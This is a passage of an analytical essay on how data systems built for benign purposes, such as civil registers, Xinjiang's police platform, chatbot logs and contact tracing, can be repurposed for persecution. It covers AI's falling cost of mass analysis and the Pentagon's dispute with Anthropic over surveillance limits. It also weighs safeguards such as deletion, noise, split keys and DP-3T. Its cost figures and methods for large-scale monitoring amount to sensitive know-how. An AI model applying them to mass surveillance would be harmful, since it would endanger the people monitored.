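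The rules could be simple because the authorities were willing to suspect almost anyone. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who seldom used their front door, had more children than the law allowed or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* that surveillance makes repression more precise and cost-effective, but precision can't have been a priority in Xinjiang, given how broad these criteria were.

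The platform still needed human labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit families and report on them, and some later had to stay in people's homes. Officials typed details such as a resident's height and blood type into the platform. One official said that colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened" from keeping up with the work it required. EFF also noted how much manual work the system needed.

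Those 200,000 people were more than twice the Stasi's full-time staff in 1989, although the 200,000 had other jobs and may not all have served at once. The authorities in Xinjiang built their system quickly partly because they could borrow workers from the rest of the state. A junta could not do this if half the civil service refused to work for it.

### Civil records in a police platform

The platform covered everyone in Xinjiang, not only people the police already suspected. It was built for repression, yet it had the near-complete coverage that is one of the main reasons to think systems built for benign ends are especially dangerous. Some of its data came from home visits and checkpoints, and the rest came from records that businesses and other parts of the state already kept.

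According to Human Rights Watch, the platform drew on records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning and banking. The app's code shows that it also drew on electricity use and parcel deliveries. If a household used an unusual amount of power, an officer might have to visit and choose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances or building work. An electricity company needs meter readings to bill its customers, and most of them would accept that purpose.

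Sania and colleagues found that databases of second-hand cars were also connected to the platform, citing a 2019 notice from Xinjiang's commerce department about promoting the car industry. The platform alerted officers to second-hand cars at checkpoints, and the officers then had to find out whether the driver was the registered owner. A buyer who was slow to transfer the registration could therefore come under suspicion because of a record of an ordinary sale.

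The police had also begun preparing long before the contract. China's Ministry of Public Security started linking police databases across the country in about 2000, and a national identity number already connected many of each person's records. Even the app's communications software had been advertised by the contractor since 2014. The ten months between the procurement notices and the mass detentions were mostly spent connecting existing systems.

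The Xinjiang platform is therefore a system built for repression but made partly out of systems built for benign ends, so it is hard to say which kind did the harm. The electricity readings would have remained a billing record without the police and the camps, but the civil records gave the police much information that they would otherwise have had to get through searches and home visits.

### Six systems compared

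Sania, Ziosi and Barez looked for features that make AI systems useful for authoritarian practices, whatever the form of government. Their June 2026 study compares six systems.

| System | Country | Use | Status according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers | United States | Local policing | Expanding |
| Live face-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Expanding |
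| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing Xinjiang | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Face recognition in the Moscow metro | Expanding |

The researchers used audits, procurement notices, press investigations and other public sources to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. At each stage they looked for features that could serve six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or repressing people before they act. They found many of the same features in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected the features to differ a lot.

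One such feature was the linking of large sets of data, which the study found in the American, British, Chinese and Russian police systems. Another was weak limits on the people using a system. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement. Britain has no specific law on face recognition, so the officers who operate it from vans decide largely for themselves what use is proportionate. The Israeli military says its analysts check that each person Lavender identifies is a lawful target, but press investigations found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was male.

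Sania and colleagues also distinguish centralised systems, which one authority controls, from fragmented ones. The Xinjiang platform and Sfera are centralised, so few people can refuse an order, and adding another database is fairly easy. Flock's network is fragmented among police departments, businesses and residents' associations. That makes it hard to say who is responsible for an abusive search, and no single decision can shut the network down.

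One advantage of fragmentation, which the study doesn't discuss, is that an American town can cancel its Flock contract without asking anyone else, while a county in Xinjiang has no such choice. But cancelling protects residents only on the town's own roads, because cameras in the next town can still record their cars.

SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Amsterdam's welfare department built it to flag applications that might be fraudulent. In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens or had a non-Western nationality. The city abandoned it after a series of bias audits, citing data showing it did worse than the existing method.

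Amsterdam could drop SlimmeCheck more easily because it had tested the system on a small scale and published the results. Applicants could also still get their benefits without it, whereas pensions can't be paid without a pension register. But SlimmeCheck didn't work well. It is harder to give up a working system over what a later government might do with it, and the city presumably kept its welfare records.

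The study can't show how much the form of government matters. It records whether a feature is present, not how much harm results, so a cancelled welfare pilot and a system for choosing military targets count equally as cases. The researchers chose the six cases partly because enough public information about them existed in English. They did not examine features that might prevent abuse, leaving those for later work. Without data on those features, it is impossible to tell why linked databases lead to mass detention in one country and not in another.

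They also confuse Sfera with the metro's payment system, which makes Sfera look more like a convenience for passengers that the police later took over than it was.

### Whether a regime would have built it anyway

Four cases allow a rough test of the reply that a determined regime would build whatever it needed.

| System | What its builders started with | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| German list of Jews in the Netherlands | A current population register and the clerks who ran it | About nine months from decree to checked list |
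| Xinjiang's platform | Digital civil records, identity numbers and a national police network | About ten months from procurement notices to mass detention |
| Myanmar's population database | Scattered paper records | About two years from the coup to airport checks, and four to highway checks |
| The Stasi | A new ministry that had to recruit its informers | Decades to reach full size |

The builders who started with good records and a working administration were the fastest. Critics of benign-origin systems would expect this, but four cases can't prove them right, especially since the builders had different aims and technology. China was also far richer than Myanmar, and the Stasi was useful to the regime long before it reached full size.

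The harm attributable to a ready-made system depends heavily on how long the government would have taken to build its own. In the earlier illustration, the ready-made system accounts for about 83 of the 1,000 units of harm if building one would have taken ten months, and 400 if it would have taken four years.

For a government like China's, the reply is largely right. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and controlled the state's civil records long before it built the platform, so no earlier government could have protected people in Xinjiang by keeping fewer records. The Party also had the money, police and officials to collect most of what it lacked. But the ten months are a poor guide to what a regime without such records could do. They include the time it took to connect the databases but not the years it took to fill them, so Xinjiang does not show that a new junta would soon catch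 up.

Some of those records were irreplaceable. The search that found the 4,122 account holders went back to September 2015, six months before the contractor announced its deal. The app also prompted officers to look for people who had dropped out of the state's records since 1 January 2016, and for people who had stopped using a smartphone. A regime that starts collecting data today can identify people who have no phone, but it needs older records or an informant to learn which of them gave one up.

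## How AI changes the cost of using old data

A persecutor can use old records only if somebody can search them, and until recently that took a lot of people. Stasi officers had to search their paper files by hand. Digital storage made searching harder, because cameras and phone networks produce far more data than typists did. According to The Insider, Chinese state bodies collected more video and text than they could analyse.

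The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Watching them all around the clock would take more than 33 million people working 50-hour weeks, about a fifth of the American workforce, even if each person could watch ten screens at once. So most footage sits unwatched until its owner deletes it. This has protected privacy much as the cost of a surveillance team did before GPS, but AI is now removing that protection.

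### What software can do with stored data

Russia's security service, the FSB, has had an interception system called SORM since the mid-1990s. It records calls and texts and stores them for years. An officer once needed an hour to listen to an hour of tape, but The Insider reports that software now turns speech into text as people talk. An officer could search the transcripts of thousands of calls for a name in seconds. The authorities also compare phone locations from SORM with footage from face-recognition cameras.

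Software from the Chinese company Watrix can identify people by their walk from up to 50 metres away, even when their faces are covered, with an accuracy above 90%. But in a crowd of 10,000 people, an error rate of even 5% would produce 500 wrong names.

Language models have made more difference to work that requires understanding. Chinese internet users got round a ban on the word *hexie* ("harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship) by writing the characters for "river crab", which sound much the same. Automatic filters didn't catch the substitution, so internet companies employed thousands of people to find posts like these. Models can now recognise puns, sarcasm and upside-down text, and the companies need people mainly to train the software and decide the most sensitive political cases.

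Models can also help link scattered writing to one person. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Boaz Barak, 2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can strip anonymity from ordinary, unstructured data on a large scale. Linking two databases used to require a shared field, such as an identity number. Removing the names from a database no longer makes it safe to keep if a model can match people by the places they mention and the way they write.

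The Argument, an American magazine, stresses that models interpret data as well as collect it. A metro's journey log, for example, lists only times and stations. By comparing it with a calendar of religious services and protests, a clerk could work out whether one passenger probably attends a certain mosque or went to a certain rally. A model could do this for five million passengers, which a clerk could not, and write a paragraph about each one it picked out.

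Welfare records have already been used this way, though more crudely. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for their risk of benefit fraud. The paper groups SyRI with other secret scoring systems whose discriminatory features went undetected for years.

Most of this evidence concerns what the software can do, and officials have reasons to exaggerate. In July 2026 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee said AI had helped his staff process terabytes of footage and identify hundreds of suspects, but nobody outside the agency can check that. Another Russian project, Pauk ("spider"), was supposed to scan the news for opposition figures and forecast protests. It failed because the contractor could not build a stable service. The systems in Xinjiang and Myanmar relied on simple rules or on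 clerks who looked people up by hand, and they still led to many arrests.

### The price of processing every camera in America

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost for an AI model to process footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. Companies charge for such models by the token, a small unit of text or image. Patel assumed a fairly good open model costs ten cents per million tokens.

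| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cameras | 100 million |
| Frames per camera each year, at one every ten seconds | 3.15 million |
| Frames from all cameras | 315 trillion |
| Tokens, at 1,000 per frame | 315 quadrillion |
| Cost, at $0.10 per million tokens | $31.5 billion a year |

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. It works out at about $315 a year for each camera, or 86 cents a day.

Patel's forecast for later years is less secure. It assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would bring the bill to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. Patel suggests that by 2030 the bill might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House, and at that rate it would be about $3 million. If prices only halved each year, the 2030 bill would be about $2 billion, which only a rich government could afford.

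Sampling one frame every ten seconds would miss most passing cars, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 140 metres in that time. Processing a frame every second would cost ten times as much, but simple motion detection could bring the cost down again by skipping the hours when nothing moves.

The estimate covers only the cost of running the model, not the cost of sending and storing the footage. It also assumes that somebody has connected all the cameras, many of which belong to shops and homeowners. Russia is trying to build a single national network, but most of its cameras are still not connected to AI. A model that describes a frame also doesn't identify the people in it unless the operator has a file of faces.

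But a persecutor doesn't need to process footage from every camera. At Patel's prices, processing a day's footage from 10,000 cameras in a city that has just had a protest would cost about $8,600.

Text is far cheaper to process than video. If someone sends and receives 100 messages a day, each 30 tokens long, a year of messages comes to about 1.1 million tokens and would cost 11 cents to process. A government that already had the messages of 100 million people could process a year of them for about $11 million. So for messages, the cost of analysis already offers little protection, even if Patel is wrong about how fast prices will fall.

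### Why cheap analysis cuts both ways

AI strengthens the argument against systems built for benign ends because records that nobody had time to read can now be used for surveillance, without new sensors. It may also do some of the work for which a successor government would otherwise need capable officials like those in the formerly Prussian towns.

Barak gives the example of a tax agency whose workforce is AI. Its leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale, with no employees to leak the plan or refuse to take part. Training the model to refuse abusive orders might not prevent this, because a model that handles one audit at a time may have no information about why someone chose that person. A human inspector who reads the news may notice that everyone on the audit list belongs to the opposition.

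But a government that starts from nothing can buy the same software, which weakens the argument. The earlier example with two kinds of abuser shows how much this matters. In that example, the weak governments could never build a system and had only a 10% chance of understanding seized records. AI could change their position in two ways.

| What AI does for weak governments | Harm an inherited register adds per takeover |
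|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 units |
| Raises their chance of using the register to 90% | 462.5 units |
| Does that and lets them build their own system in three months | About 24 units |

In the last row, the register adds less harm than it did before AI, but people are in more danger than ever because every abuser can monitor them. Keeping fewer records would do little to protect people.

The last row probably goes too far, because a model can't analyse what nobody recorded. A junta could rent a good model on its first day in power, but to learn who went to a meeting three years ago, it would need a log that a phone company or a metro had kept. To monitor people now, it would also need sensors, which software can't supply. A successor that inherits both the logs and the sensors can use the model to search old records and monitor people now.

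Software that reads scanned documents could probably speed up the kind of data entry that took Myanmar's junta years, so old paper files protect the people listed in them less than they used to. AI has therefore made a benign system's equipment and clerks easier to replace, and its archive more valuable.

AI hasn't replaced the police. If software processed the messages of 100 million people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the police would have 100,000 innocent people to investigate. A government that cared about these mistakes would need a large staff to sort them out, while one that didn't could detain most of the people flagged, as the authorities in Xinjiang did.

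### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also meet resistance if the company that makes the AI model refuses to let it be used for surveillance. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, did so in February 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contract still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's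 products within 180 days.

Anthropic said domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It did not object to military work in general. In a television interview, Amodei said the country had to defend itself against autocratic adversaries such as China and Russia (WBUR, 2026).

The government gave three main reasons for refusing the restrictions. Officials said the law already prohibited mass surveillance, so a contract did not need to. They also worried about depending on a supplier that could change how its product behaved. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He added that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt the software would keep working. Anthropic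 suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Finally, the administration accused the company of trying to dictate military policy, which is a job for people who answer to voters.

The worry about suppliers is serious. Patel strongly supports Anthropic's refusal but, as defence secretary, would probably have turned down the same deal. Patel imagines Elon Musk selling Starlink satellite access to the military while reserving the right to cancel if he decided that Congress had not authorised a war. No army could rely on a network on those terms. Patel objects that Hegseth tried to ruin Anthropic when he could have bought from someone else. An early analysis in Lawfare similarly accepted that there were reliability concerns with Claude, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

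The claim that the law already prevents mass surveillance is weaker. Patel argues that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with banks or phone companies, and that the government may collect it in bulk. That argument was too sweeping even when Patel made it, as the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision on phone locations later confirmed. But agencies can still buy a great deal of personal data, and what counts as "lawful" depends on how officials read the law. Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA gathered almost every American's phone records under a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. A contract that permits every lawful use would therefore permit some surveillance that agencies have so far lacked the staff to carry out.

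OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Barak says the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data bought from companies, and that OpenAI will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for now. If so, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI close to one it rejected from another company, perhaps because the two contracts differ over who enforces it. Barak also argues that imperfect safeguards built into the model could still work, since mass surveillance takes so many requests that the safeguards would catch some of them.

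That protection may not last. Patel expects that by 2028 anyone will be able to download an open model good enough to take notes on a camera feed. The government could then run it on its own computers without needing any company's cooperation.

### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her order still left the military free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

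On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the law covers any manipulation of a product that could deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the military could not keep using old ones "trapped in amber".

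Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its public views, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Neither court had to decide whether using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would be legal.

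On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the designation remains in force. The Pentagon had in any case planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

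Henderson's warning matters more for surveillance than the loss of one contract does. If the designation survives, other AI companies will have a strong reason not to insist on their own limits.

### Safety monitoring of AI conversations

AI companies also hold a new archive that a successor might want. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions, often in more detail than they would give any government office. The companies scan these conversations for signs that someone is planning violence, building a weapon or abusing a child. Most users could accept that purpose, so the monitoring has a benign origin.

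The companies keep conversations for varying lengths of time. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps them for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them, and otherwise for 30 days. If its safety software flags a conversation, the company may keep the conversation for two years and the software's scores for seven, which in effect gives it a list of people once flagged as suspicious.

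OpenAI said in the same month that its staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and that it may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not reporting people at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy.

The pressure since then has been to report more. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, because it had seen no imminent threat. Canadian ministers objected, and the company promised to refer more cases. That decision is understandable after such an attack, but a lower threshold also means passing on more conversations from people who would never have hurt anyone. A government could also later ask for other kinds of conversation.

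Courts can override a company's promises to delete data. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. That general duty ended in September. In November the judge ordered the company to give the publishers' side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users had no part in the dispute. Removing the identifying details protected them somewhat, but less than it once would have, given what Lermen and colleagues found about anonymous text.

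A case from February 2026 shows how much a search of such an archive can reveal. OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Investigators used a hashtag from the user's prompts to find related posts elsewhere online, which exposed a network of hundreds of employees and thousands of fake accounts, The Insider reports. A government with the same access could search for a protest slogan to find the organisers.

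## Safeguards and what each one withstands

In 2025 a court order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete old conversations, but no court could have recovered conversations that the company had already erased. Deleting data is a stronger safeguard than promising to delete it, because it leaves nothing to misuse and doesn't depend on anyone keeping their word. Both are attempts to restore some of the obstacles to abuse that a ready-made surveillance system removes.

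Seltzer and Anderson describe five kinds of safeguard: substantive, methodological, organisational, legal and ethical. They think few are absolute and that most work by making misuse more expensive or more politically damaging. A government that can't get the data it wants may still persecute people, but less efficiently, so more of them may survive. A safeguard that protects data well against a thief may do little to stop a new government from misusing it.

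### Leaving information out

A substantive safeguard is a decision not to collect, or not to keep, information that links a person to a vulnerable group. Seltzer and Anderson report that the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register shortly after the Second World War. In 1978 France banned most computer storage of personal data on race, union membership, and political, philosophical or religious opinions.

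If the Dutch had removed religion from their population cards in 1938, the Germans could not have planned for mayors to copy the names of Jews from them. The Germans would still have had everyone's address, and they could still have ordered Jews to register in January 1941. But fewer people would have thought it pointless to hide that they were Jewish, and more might have risked not registering.

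This kind of safeguard offers some protection against all three routes to abuse. An intruder can't steal a fact that nobody recorded, and a government that wants it has to ask people, who may lie or stay away. But it is hard to know which facts to leave out. Persecutors have usually chosen their victims by race, ethnicity, religion, language or origin, but Seltzer and Anderson note that some have targeted city dwellers, people with advanced education or everyone who could read. A state can hardly run schools without recording who attended them. Software can also infer a missing fact from other records, for example by using a metro's journey log to identify passengers who probably attend a mosque.

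### Samples and deliberate errors

Methodological safeguards still ask the sensitive question but make the answers less useful for finding people. One such safeguard is to ask only a sample of the population. In a town of 10,000 people, 200 of whom belong to a persecuted minority, a 5% sample would include about ten members of the minority and leave out the other 190 or so.

A statistical office can also put errors into the data on purpose by swapping answers between records, altering some at random, or merging detailed categories into broad ones. Suppose the office in the same town reverses the answer about minority membership for a random 5% of people. On average, the records will then correctly list 190 members of the minority and wrongly list 490 other people. Only 28% of the 680 people listed will belong to the minority.

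The office can still estimate the true total if it knows the error rate. With no minority members, errors would produce 500 entries, and each real member adds 0.9 to that number on average. The estimate is therefore (680 − 500) ÷ 0.9, or 200.

These errors would protect people only from a government that wanted to avoid arresting the wrong person, because one that didn't care could detain all 680 and catch 95% of the minority. The office must also destroy the original answers, or a successor can use those instead. The method suits statistics much better than administration, since a pension office can't pay people if it deliberately records the wrong address.

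Sampling and errors may not hide where a group lives, either. Seltzer and Anderson think most national surveys would be little use for planning a local operation because they cover only a few clusters of households. But a sample spread evenly through a census could produce useful mesodata if the office published results for small areas.

### Dividing up the records

Organisational safeguards divide control so that no one person or office can misuse the whole system. At the US Census Bureau, for example, a committee decides on releases that might threaten confidentiality, and it is independent of the divisions that produce the data.

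Seltzer and Anderson describe a stronger arrangement from a survey on a sensitive subject. The researchers kept the answers in one file and people's identities in another. They kept a third "bridge" file, which linked the two, in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order anyone to hand it over. Police who seized the first two files would know who had taken part and what people had said, but not who had said what.

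The bridge file could withstand a change of government or a burglary at the survey office. It would fail if researchers at home could fetch it under pressure, or if the answers alone were detailed enough to identify people. It suits a survey better than a welfare office, which needs to link names to payments every month.

The Netherlands deliberately keeps its population register decentralised, which Seltzer and Anderson also count as a safeguard. There is reason to doubt how well this works, because Dutch municipalities already held the register cards in 1940 and nearly all of them helped to register Jews. Decentralisation gives local officials a chance to refuse, but it helps only if they are willing to do so. Heldring found that towns with more Nazi voters accounted for most of the extra deportations on the Prussian side.

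Sania and colleagues argue that centralisation makes it easier for a government to capture the bodies that are supposed to oversee a system.

### Confidentiality law and the War Powers Acts

Most countries have laws that forbid statistical offices to reveal what individuals have told them. According to Seltzer and Anderson, these laws seem to work well in normal times. But in a crisis, a legislature can suspend them, a government can override them by decree, or officials can ignore them. The United States set aside the confidentiality of its census in both world wars.

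In the second, this took less than four months. The *Second War Powers Act* (1942) became law on 27 March 1942. Under the heading "Utilization of Vital War Information", it let the president order special census investigations for the war and cut back ordinary statistical work. In a later history of the confidentiality of business data, Anderson and Seltzer write that section 1402 explicitly set aside the Census Act's protections. The secretary of commerce could then give information about individuals to other parts of the government.

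The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The newspaper also reports that the Secret Service wanted the names of Japanese Americans in Washington because it was investigating reported threats to the president. The release was legal, which is a problem for anyone who relies on confidentiality law, because the people bound by the promise had helped to remove it.

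The law left a paper trail because requests went through the Commerce Department. Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes how the researchers found no evidence at the bureau, then found it in the records of the department's chief clerk. The records were useful to historians, who found them more than sixty years later, too late to help the people on the list.

The wartime power ended in 1947. Anderson writes that other wording still allowed the release of individual records until 1976, when Congress removed most of that wording.

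A constitutional limit is harder to suspend. *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, a Volokh Conspiracy post based on part of Volokh's 2003 article, argues that such limits can even make moderate policies easier to pass. People who would accept street cameras may vote against them for fear of a permanent archive. If the constitution forbids the archive, they can safely vote for the cameras. Volokh adds that this works only as far as people trust the courts. The Supreme Court's 1944 decision upholding the removal of Japanese Americans shows why people might not trust them.

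### Professional codes

Ethical safeguards are professional standards for what statisticians should refuse to do. The International Statistical Institute adopted a declaration on ethics in 1986, and the United Nations Statistical Commission published principles for official statistics in 1994. According to Seltzer and Anderson, such codes remind people in ordinary times to think about harm before ambition or technical interest carries them too far. In a panic, staff can unite around the codes when the law no longer helps.

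The first job matters because of zealous professionals such as Lentz and Capt. A code might make someone like Lentz hesitate, but we can't tell from Seltzer and Anderson's wartime cases, because every code they cite dates from 1985 or later. A code also needs people to follow it, and Barak's imagined tax agency would have no people.

The following table compares the five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | If the same government changes the use | If a new government inherits the system | If an outsider captures it |
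|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a sensitive fact | Officials must ask for it or infer it | The same, but the government may punish silence | A thief gets nothing; an occupier can order people to register |
| Samples and deliberate errors | Individuals are hard to find if nobody kept the originals | The same | The same |
| Dividing control | Any office can refuse or raise the alarm | The government can replace those who refuse | A thief must break into several places; an occupier can give orders to all of them |
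| Confidentiality law | Courts can enforce it until lawmakers suspend it | The government can repeal it | Almost no protection |
| Professional codes | Staff may refuse or talk to the press | The government can dismiss them | Staff may hide records from an occupier, but a code won't stop a thief |

### Contact tracing without a central record

During the COVID-19 pandemic, European researchers designed a contact-tracing system that would leave little to repurpose. Most such designs start with a central database and then restrict who may search it. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, instead kept the record of people's meetings on their own phones. The simplest version of their system, known as DP-3T, works as follows:

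1. Each phone creates a secret random number, called a seed. Every day it puts the seed through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and uses the result as the next day's seed.
2. From the day's seed, the phone calculates a set of temporary identifiers and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. If it changes identifier every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day.
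3. Nearby phones store each identifier they receive, with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They do not store a name or place.
4. If someone tests positive and the health authority approves, that person can upload the seed from the first day they were infectious. The phone then switches to a new random seed.
5. Other phones download the uploaded seeds, recalculate the identifiers and look for matches in their own memory. A phone that finds enough close contact warns its owner.

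The server never receives a record of who met whom. For each infected person it stores a 32-byte seed and a two-byte date, so the records of 10,000 people would take up about 340 kilobytes. Someone who seized the server would have a list of random numbers and dates. An uploaded seed doesn't reveal the identifiers a person used before becoming infectious, because nobody can reverse the hash function. Phones and the server delete their data after 14 days, so the stored data disappears once people stop using the system.

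This would have made Singapore's police request much less useful, since the health ministry would have had no contact records to hand over. Police could still seize two suspects' phones and check whether one had stored the other's identifiers. But they would need both phones within two weeks and would have to repeat the work for every pair of people.

The designers gave up several functions to achieve this. The system can't check whether infected people stay at home, find places where many people catch the virus, such as restaurants, or show who infected whom. Troncoso and colleagues had first planned to let users share data with epidemiologists, but removed that purpose in May 2020 and said research needed a separate analysis.

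The design also moved some of the privacy risk onto infected people. *TraceSecure* (2020), which proposed a rival system, objected that publishing infected users' broadcasts lets other users work out which of their contacts are ill. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concluded that DP-3T protected infected people less well than their contacts. Someone with enough Bluetooth receivers could also trace an infected person's past movements through a neighbourhood. Troncoso and colleagues offered two other versions that make this harder and let users withhold periods such as a Friday night, but phones would have to download more data.

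A larger problem is that governments and companies can change software. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) warns that building contact tracing into a phone's operating system creates "a dormant functionality for mass surveillance". Health authorities could still build a centralised system on top of it. DP-3T protects past meetings very well because the records no longer exist, but it can't control what the next update does.

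### Bostrom's case for surveillance on standby

Deleting data doesn't help if a system's purpose is to watch everyone. Bostrom (2019), a philosopher then at Oxford, argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that there may be a good reason to build such a system. His hypothesis is that some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless governments become much better at preventing it.

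In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. Restricting the materials would be hopeless, so police would have to catch the attackers while they were preparing.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income. He gave the tag the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how else a government could use it.

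Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger appears, because the surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might be as short as hours or days. Governments could build it in advance and use only a fraction of its power. He accepts that this would make oppression more likely, writing that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk," even if nobody intends to turn the key. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

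Bostrom gives two reasons why the risk might be worth taking. A careful project that starts in calm times could pre-empt a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis. And even if the project made totalitarianism more likely overall, preventing the destruction of civilisation might matter more. He does not say governments should build the system, and he says the paper gives one reason in favour and leaves out most of the arguments against.

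The timing argument is a real challenge to anyone who would refuse to build such capacity. But it also shows how hard the system would be to make safe, because a government that can switch on total surveillance within hours to stop a terrorist can do so just as fast to stop an election. Bostrom offers no example to support his claim about pre-empting a worse project, and Etzioni's claim that modest surveillance prevents tyranny has the same gap.

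Bostrom's argument also applies only to surveillance that can stop acts of mass destruction that nearly everyone condemns. A license plate reader can't see someone building a bomb in a kitchen, so the argument gives little reason to keep a year of its records. Bostrom suggests that governments might begin with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the background of people who work with them. A successor government would learn far less about ordinary people from a list of laboratory equipment than from eight billion cameras.

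### Requiring several parties to agree

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to reduce the risk of misuse. The system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information they needed for a legitimate purpose. He thinks cryptography might make this possible without making the system much less effective, but says that whether it would work in practice needs more study.

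One safeguard is to encrypt the recordings and split the key among, for example, a judge, a data-protection office and an opposition party. Cryptographers can split a key so that opening the records takes all three parts, and any two reveal nothing. If each party would wrongly agree to one request in ten, and they decide independently, all three would wrongly agree to only one in a thousand.

Andrew Trask and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They treat privacy as control over which information reaches whom, and for what use. An airport sniffer dog, for example, lets officers learn whether a bag contains explosives without seeing what else is in it. With suitable encryption, a computer can similarly search records for a match without showing anyone the rest. They also include ways to check that the data and results are genuine,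 and rules about who can change the arrangement.

Those rules are the weak point if a new government takes over. It could appoint a loyal judge, close the data-protection office and ban the opposition party. The three decisions would then not be independent, so the one-in-a-thousand figure would no longer apply. The government could also keep the same procedure but change what the software looks for.

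Keeping part of the key abroad, like the survey's bridge file, would make it harder for a new government to inherit the system. But the foreign holder would gain a veto over a country's security system, which few governments would accept, and in Bostrom's emergency a slow answer could be disastrous. Requiring several parties to consent is a good defence against a rogue official or an intruder who steals one part of the key. It can delay a new government, especially if replacing the parties takes a public fight, but it can't stop one that controls all the institutions involved.

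### Destroying the records

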